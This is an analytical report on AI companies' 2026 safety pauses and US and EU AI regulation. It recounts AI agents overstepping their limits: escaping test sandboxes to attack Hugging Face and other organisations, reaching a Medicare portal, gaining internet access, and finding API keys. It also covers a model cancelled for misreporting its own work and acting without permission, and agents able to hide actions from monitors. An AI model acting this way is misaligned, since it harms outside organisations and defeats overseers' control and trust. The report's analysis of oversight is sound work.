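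Openness lets critics respond and spares everyone from relying on a rule the company no longer intends to follow. It also makes the next promise easier to assess, because people now know that Anthropic will withdraw a commitment if its leaders think keeping it would do more harm than good. Anthropic has moved its requirements under California law into a separate document, so the policy itself remains voluntary.

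A developer could make its promises more credible and still revise them as it learns, either by giving several months' notice before weakening a rule or by applying the weaker rule only to models it starts training afterwards. If Anthropic had done the second in February 2026, the AI R&D-4 threshold would still have applied to any model already in training, and the company would have had to write the affirmative case if one crossed it.

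## What companies did when safety was expensive: the events of 2026

Anthropic's rewritten policy mostly leaves its leaders to decide whether to wait once a danger has appeared, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers. In the second half of 2026, both companies faced such decisions after their models got into other organisations' computers without permission. Both stopped some of their work. OpenAI stopped more and published more about it, so most of the evidence concerns OpenAI.

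### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools. These agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which remain unnamed.

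OpenAI had some warning. In a post on long-running models, it said its earlier models would stop and return to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but a new one often kept trying and looked for ways around the sandbox. The company had paused internal access to that model after failures its tests had missed.

After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then examined the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) OpenAI first publicly disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of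 cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

By then OpenAI had announced another slowdown, for a different reason. Early evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered this information to the administration. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. But OpenAI paused only parts of the work and still intended to release Astra.

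On 18 August OpenAI wrote that the new precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller training continued. Automated monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

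On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also said that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August and now considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

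OpenAI supported its decision with new test results. It had built a simulation of the Hugging Face test, with traps to catch any model that attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, triggered the traps in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier model. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests. Astra also failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so the other safeguards had to block those.

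### What Anthropic stopped, and a late report from OpenAI

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Nearly three weeks later, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

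Both statements can be true, because Anthropic stopped particular training environments while OpenAI stopped a whole stage of training for its main models. But someone who read only the first statement would probably have concluded that Anthropic saw no need to pause any training.

OpenAI took longer to report another intrusion. In June one of its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, a week after it began releasing Astra. *Path to Astra* discusses the Hugging Face attack at length but doesn't mention the portal. OpenAI may have needed the time to work out what had happened, since it was reviewing its models' past activity on a large scale. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Still, when Astra's release began,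 customers and lawmakers were judging it without knowing about an intrusion that OpenAI had already discovered.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which it used to query a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models around 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that this was the second pause in three months and came as reports of out-of-control agents were increasing. Agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks and, on the Department of Education's site, had found developers' API keys, the codes that give software access to a service.

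On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the Astra it had just released. In the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave two reasons: the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

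OpenAI has described the decision in two ways. Altman told CNBC that it was in the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In November the company cited it as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. These descriptions are compatible, because a model that lies about its work is both a bad product and a dangerous one. But they imply different things about what OpenAI would do if customers loved a model that its safety staff thought was dangerous.

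### How OpenAI resumed

Also on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

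According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds that block progress if it does so too often. They also call for tamper-proof storage of agents' records and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model.

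OpenAI restarted its own training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines and 11 days after the pause began. It announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company said it had cut its training systems off from the internet and set teams of agents to break out of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as reporting that the agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then made repairs and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting down a run.

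This was a serious test, and OpenAI was frank about how badly some of its defences did. But it concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes may still exist. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

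By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from there to customers. The grounds for the restart that The Tribune quotes don't include a safety case, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met its own new standard when it restarted. OpenAI added that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, wording that leaves the company free to choose which decisions those bodies examine.

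That same month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with broader monitoring and stricter filters. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers can use both models, and developers pay 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

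When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to train later models from the same base. If GPT-6.2 Astra is one of them, comparing the two models' scores for deception and for staying within their authority would be the best measure of what the delay achieved.

### Which pauses the published plans required

| What the company stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Did the published plan require it? |
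|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Astra's development (OpenAI) | Early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | About four weeks | Yes, though OpenAI acted before it was sure |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release (OpenAI) | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Only through a general promise to stop if the risk became unacceptable |
| External evaluations and higher-risk training environments (Anthropic) | Its models' breaches of other organisations | Several weeks for the training environments | No |
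| Training and internal use of the most capable models (OpenAI) | A model's access to the internet | 11 days | Only through the same general promise |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | Permanently | Not through any capability threshold |

The slowdown on Astra is the clearest case of a safety framework working as intended. A test result pointed to a dangerous capability, and OpenAI delayed a valuable model without waiting for it to cause an accident. OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical, much as Anthropic had acted on the possibility that Claude Opus 4 could help people make biological weapons.

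OpenAI never had to apply its promise to "halt further development" at a critical threshold. It confirmed that Astra had crossed that threshold and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post, four days after restarting the big training run. The company may simply have finished both pieces of work at the same time. But it controlled the timing of both, so outsiders can't rule out that it delayed confirming the crossing until doing so no longer required it to stop.

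The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical, so the agents that carried out the attack were below the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development. The attack didn't involve GPT-5.3-Codex, so it can't settle the February dispute over that model, but it was the kind of harm the critics had in mind. In August OpenAI conceded that it had not been monitoring all training and use of models with tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also said it needed an approach beyond the current framework, which it is now rewriting.

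OpenAI promises to slow or stop when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and it wrote that the two-week pause "put this commitment into action". That is a fair claim, but the promise names no test result that would trigger it, so the company decides each time whether it applies. If OpenAI had carried on, critics could not have cited the promise against it.

Anthropic's duty to delay was even further from applying, since the company had not announced that any model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Its managers deserve credit for stopping work that their policy would have let them continue, but the policy's failure to require the stop counts against it.

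### Calls for a slower pace

The companies also began to call publicly for restraint. Axios reported in August that they had all adopted the mild word "pacing" and had worked together on a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes that developers host outside evaluators, coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and support cooperation between governments. Hosting evaluators was the only step Anthropic promised to take without waiting for others. Altman matched that promise, but neither company promised to slow down alone.

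Critics object that such calls let every company support restraint while waiting for another to begin. The companies can answer that this is the problem they are describing, and that publicly stating their willingness is a sensible first step when the outcome can depend on what each company expects of the others, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a statement changes expectations only if rivals can tell what it commits the company to do. "We will slow down if others do" doesn't specify which companies would have to slow down, or by how much.

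thezvi suggested something more precise the day after news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had the strongest model on the market, Claude Opus 5.5, and could afford to wait. He proposed that it release no new top-level model until the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or someone else caught up. Anthropic would have moved first at little risk, and anyone could have checked whether it was keeping its word. GPT-6.2 would have released it from the promise in November, so the whole sacrifice would have been a few weeks.

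OpenAI has since proposed going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted digest, summarises a post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or how a company would pass the check.

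### How much the pauses prove

A pause is evidence of sincerity if a company that cared only about profit would not have paused. OpenAI did give something up, since it lost weeks of training, took on a lasting expense for monitoring, and published the results of tests in which its own defences failed. thezvi, who is usually critical of the company, gave it credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and for "being loud about it".

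The delay probably cost OpenAI little for a company of its size. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the earliest date it could have released GPT-6.1 Astra, and in the meantime it could sell GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $50 billion, so losing 1% of sales for two months would have cost it roughly $80 million. The damage to its lead over competitors could have been much greater, but nobody outside the company can measure it.

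The timing of a pause weakens the signal more than its cost does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs $100 million and that another escape would cost the company $1 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation. Before July, its managers might have put the chance of an escape at 2%, for an expected loss of $20 million, and only a company that also cared about other people's losses would have paused. After the Hugging Face attack, they might have put it at 15%, for an expected loss of $150 million, and even a selfish company would have paused to make repairs.

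OpenAI was also under scrutiny from officials by then, and could expect more if it carried on as before. Its disclosures deserve somewhat less credit for the same reason. By the time OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents, Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than the two training pauses. OpenAI found the fault in internal tests before any customer had the model and, with a competitor ahead, gave up a launch planned for the following month. OpenAI may still have acted out of self-interest, because customers dislike software that misreports what it has done.

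A short pause can be appropriate, since a company should stop for as long as the repairs take. But OpenAI itself decided when each pause began, what it covered and when the repairs were good enough. It also waited 22 days to tell the public that training had resumed in October, so outsiders could not have objected in time.

The pauses are evidence against developers' argument that a company that stops alone will fall behind, which was part of Anthropic's reason for giving up its pause commitment. OpenAI stopped its most important training twice in three months without any promise from its rivals to do the same, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days into the second pause. In November OpenAI still claimed to lead Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. A leading developer can evidently stop for a few weeks without falling behind.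 But Anthropic's leaders feared a pause lasting years under their old policy, and no company has tried one that long.

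## Lobbying and the laws built on company plans

If no developer can risk a long pause while its rivals carry on, the obvious remedy is a law that binds all of them. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each called for rules of some kind, and their companies also lobby over what the rules contain. The main American laws so far require developers to write a safety plan and follow it, but do not specify how safe the plan must be.

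### What counts as regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought established firms often welcome rules because licences and standards keep newcomers out. Later writers extended the idea to industries that obtain weak rules, lax enforcement or no rules at all.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that scholars conclude far too readily that regulators have been captured. Scholars often cite as evidence an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to fight the new federal railroad commission. Olney predicted that as the commission aged, it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows that a lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected capture, but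 not that it happened.

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended this change and did enough to explain a good part of it. A law that merely happens to suit an industry doesn't meet that standard. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would gain from scrapping or replacing the rules. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding", since people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases.

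Regulators need to know how the technology works, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies, so influence alone is not capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this dependence, the speed of change and the concentration of resources in a few firms make AI especially prone to capture. The same person often gives both useful and self-interested advice. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave lawmakers helpful information, mixed with points that suited their employer.

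### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed the staffer for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the main interview study of capture in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British policy experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

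| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
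| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured AI policy. When they worried about the future, the majority feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs billions.

Two of their remarks anticipated later laws. One expert thought voluntary plans such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. The former staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to adopt their existing practices, since they would avoid new costs and their competitors would have to meet the same standard.

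The counts measure how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any policy. Wei and colleagues also showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, which probably shaped some of the answers. They chose people partly through referrals, and because the sample included no current company staff, it may be too suspicious of companies. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage of global AI events instead. They identified 27 patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can document what lobbyists did in public, but they seldom show whether the lobbying changed a law.

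### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California provides a better test because it considered two laws on the same subject a year apart. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers changed it. It wanted the state to penalise companies mainly after harm occurred, and it objected to a new regulatory agency. After lawmakers accepted many of its requests, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he did not endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it.

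Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* sets out several of the differences:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
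| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have set a maximum penalty of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. Those penalties would have applied only if the violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat. A company that broke its own plan without causing either would have faced less risk of a fine under SB 1047 than under SB 53.

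SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a major new model, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

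Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing, in the words of the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This turns a published promise into a legal duty, but the company still decides what to promise. The law doesn't say how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to hold it back. A developer may also change its framework, even to weaken a rule, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

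Lawmakers softened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis from the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another amendment removed a duty to publish risk assessments of models that developers use only internally. The state receives summaries of these assessments but must keep them confidential. Removing the duty to publish may be the change most harmful to the public, given that the attack on Hugging Face came from agents OpenAI was testing internally.

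Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying the requirements "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. It had asked Newsom in August to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Trade groups representing large technology companies opposed the bill.

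Anthropic's endorsement closely fits the former staffer's prediction. It also fits the more generous reading that Anthropic wanted to stop careful companies, including itself, from becoming careless. Either way, the law probably required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing.

### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its explanation, the new Frontier Compliance Framework, describes how Anthropic tests for and reduces the dangers of cyber attacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models that sabotage work or escape control. The framework also covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

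Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal obligations. It called the document "our voluntary safety policy" and said it would describe what the company believes best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements. In the policy's February and August 2026 editions, Anthropic also says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures against catastrophic risks, so it will use separate documents where the law requires more or something different.

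This explanation is reasonable. If the state could fine Anthropic for missing any goal in its policy, Anthropic's lawyers would press the company to set fewer and vaguer goals. A single document would also have to change whenever another government passed a law. But because the two documents are separate, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy without breaching the framework that SB 53 enforces. For example, if it published a Risk Report two months late, it would owe a fine only if the compliance framework contained the same deadline.

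When it published the compliance framework, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon such commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". Less than ten weeks later, it dropped its pause commitment from the voluntary policy and gave competition as a main reason. It did this openly, so it did not contradict itself. SB 53 allows amendments, so the law would not have prevented the change even if the pause commitment had been in the compliance framework. The state could only have fined Anthropic for breaking the commitment while it was still in force.

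### Other states and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature originally passed. After the technology industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, she negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

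Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed two California bills on outside checks: SB 813, on private bodies that would certify developers, and AB 1405, on auditors of AI systems. Their support suggests that developers don't resist all outside checks, though a company may prefer an auditor it hires to an inspector it can't replace.

Opposition to these laws has also come from the White House. A Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter doesn't show whether the administration acted for the industry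 or from its own belief that states should leave AI alone.

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. A developer that signs still writes its own framework, but it must give the framework to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaching the Act. At Anthropic's August revenue rate, that would be nearly $2 billion, about 1,950 times California's maximum for one violation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses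 must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### The White House accord and Congress

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describe four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to make sure managers fix the problems auditors find.

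The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. Mondaq points out that it also doesn't say who the auditors will be or set detailed standards for what they must test. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will easily be able to check whether the companies have hired an auditor on time, but they can't judge whether the second deadline has been met without knowing what the minimum standards are.

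Congress has spent much of the year arguing about whether a federal law should override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a much stronger bargain in September, which would let Washington block unsafe models and give developers a duty of care to the public, but would also override state laws.

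Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Those are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Replacing the state laws with an equally strict federal law would give companies one set of rules instead of several, while a weaker one would free them from rules they had failed to defeat in the states.

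Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new AI with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory frameworks, but describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other controls the White House.

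Industry representatives argue that a national standard would make rules consistent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. This is true of many AI laws but applies only weakly to SB 53, which exempts small companies from its main duties. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" in response to the idea of a three-year suspension.

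### Political money on both sides

Lobbying on AI grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, with 85% of them hired by industry. They add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

AI companies, executives and investors then turned to election spending. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. It later became a main backer of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the fund $25 million that year. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political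 funds, including one for California.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift is some evidence that Anthropic wants regulation, because a company that only wanted to look responsible could have stopped at a public endorsement. But the gift was small for Anthropic, which took in $20 million about every three hours at August's revenue rate. Rules modelled on its own practices would also cost it less than they would cost rivals that have to catch up.

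Brockman's donations were his own, and he may oppose state rules for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. But he owns a large stake in the company and helps run it. A legislator considering a bill that OpenAI dislikes has reason to take notice of the donations, even if nobody at the company mentions them.

### Do the laws show capture?

The positions the companies took are easier to compare provision by provision.

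| Provision | Who gains from it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write their own frameworks | Companies that already had one | Anthropic endorsed it, and California and New York adopted it |
| Main duties exempt smaller developers | New competitors | Anthropic supported the exemption |
| Low maximum penalties | Large developers | Both states cut the original figure |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | The public | New York kept the deadline, though California allows 15 days |
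| A ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws | Developers that oppose state rules | Much of the industry wanted it and Anthropic opposed it; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |

Stigler's original version of capture doesn't fit SB 53 well. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But SB 53 does little to keep out new competitors, because a new company would face its main duties only after it had grown large.

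The version that Wei's interviewees feared, in which industry obtains weak rules, fits better. Applying Carpenter and Moss's test to California requires some view of the public interest. One possible view is that a developer should lose more than it gains by breaking its safety plan, and that someone independent should check whether it complies. By that standard, the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 went away from the public interest, because the final law requires no audits and its penalty is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Someone who puts more weight on open research or on keeping AI companies in California would judge the changes differently.

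The industry's responsibility for the shift is harder to establish. OpenAI, Google and Meta openly opposed SB 1047, so their intention is clear. But several Democratic members of Congress and prominent academics also opposed it, and Newsom gave his own reason for the veto, that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security. He then asked outside experts for advice. They recommended an approach based largely on transparency, and SB 53 takes that approach. The legislature's list of amendments doesn't show who asked for the lower penalty. In New York, fines were lowered after companies lobbied, which is more suggestive of industry influence but doesn't prove it.

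The evidence is therefore enough to suspect weak capture but not to establish it. The public is better off with SB 53 than with no law, because developers now face legal risk if they ignore their published frameworks. The companies also lost some of these fights and were not all on the same side. Emails between lobbyists and the lawmakers who rewrote the penalties would be better evidence of whether capture occurred than the texts of the laws.

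### Who should write the standard

Companies argue that rules should be flexible because AI changes quickly. Anthropic wants a federal law that makes safety practices public without requiring technical methods that may soon make no sense. Its own biological tests support this argument, since a law written in 2023 might have required tests that stopped being informative within two years.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who briefly advised the Trump White House, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a central government regulator would be prone to capture, and not only by AI companies. He argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies all stand to lose from AI and could press a regulator to protect them from it. He adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Ball proposes that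 private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. In return, these developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Ball is right that a regulator can serve interests other than the public's. But his proposal takes standard-setting away from the developer as well, so it doesn't support laws that let each company write its own standards. If developers can choose among several certifying bodies under his proposal, the bodies may compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies seem to have done when Fitch grew. Government oversight could prevent this only if officials knew enough to notice it, and Ball doubts that they can keep up.

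Accounting offers another model. Listed American companies prepare their own accounts and pay their own auditors, but an independent private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under the supervision of the markets regulator. Its members must give up their previous jobs. Since 2002 a compulsory levy on listed companies has funded the board, so a company that dislikes a rule can't withdraw its money. Under the White House accord, by contrast, an auditor may have only the developer's own controls to test it against.

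The accounting board gave in to political pressure despite its independence. In the 1990s it proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have lowered the profits that many technology firms reported. Companies lobbied Congress, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the proposal, and the board dropped it for a decade. An independent AI standards body would face similar pressure from companies with more money.

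Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed such a body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* explains that once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The industry would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. Altman called the proposal thoughtful.

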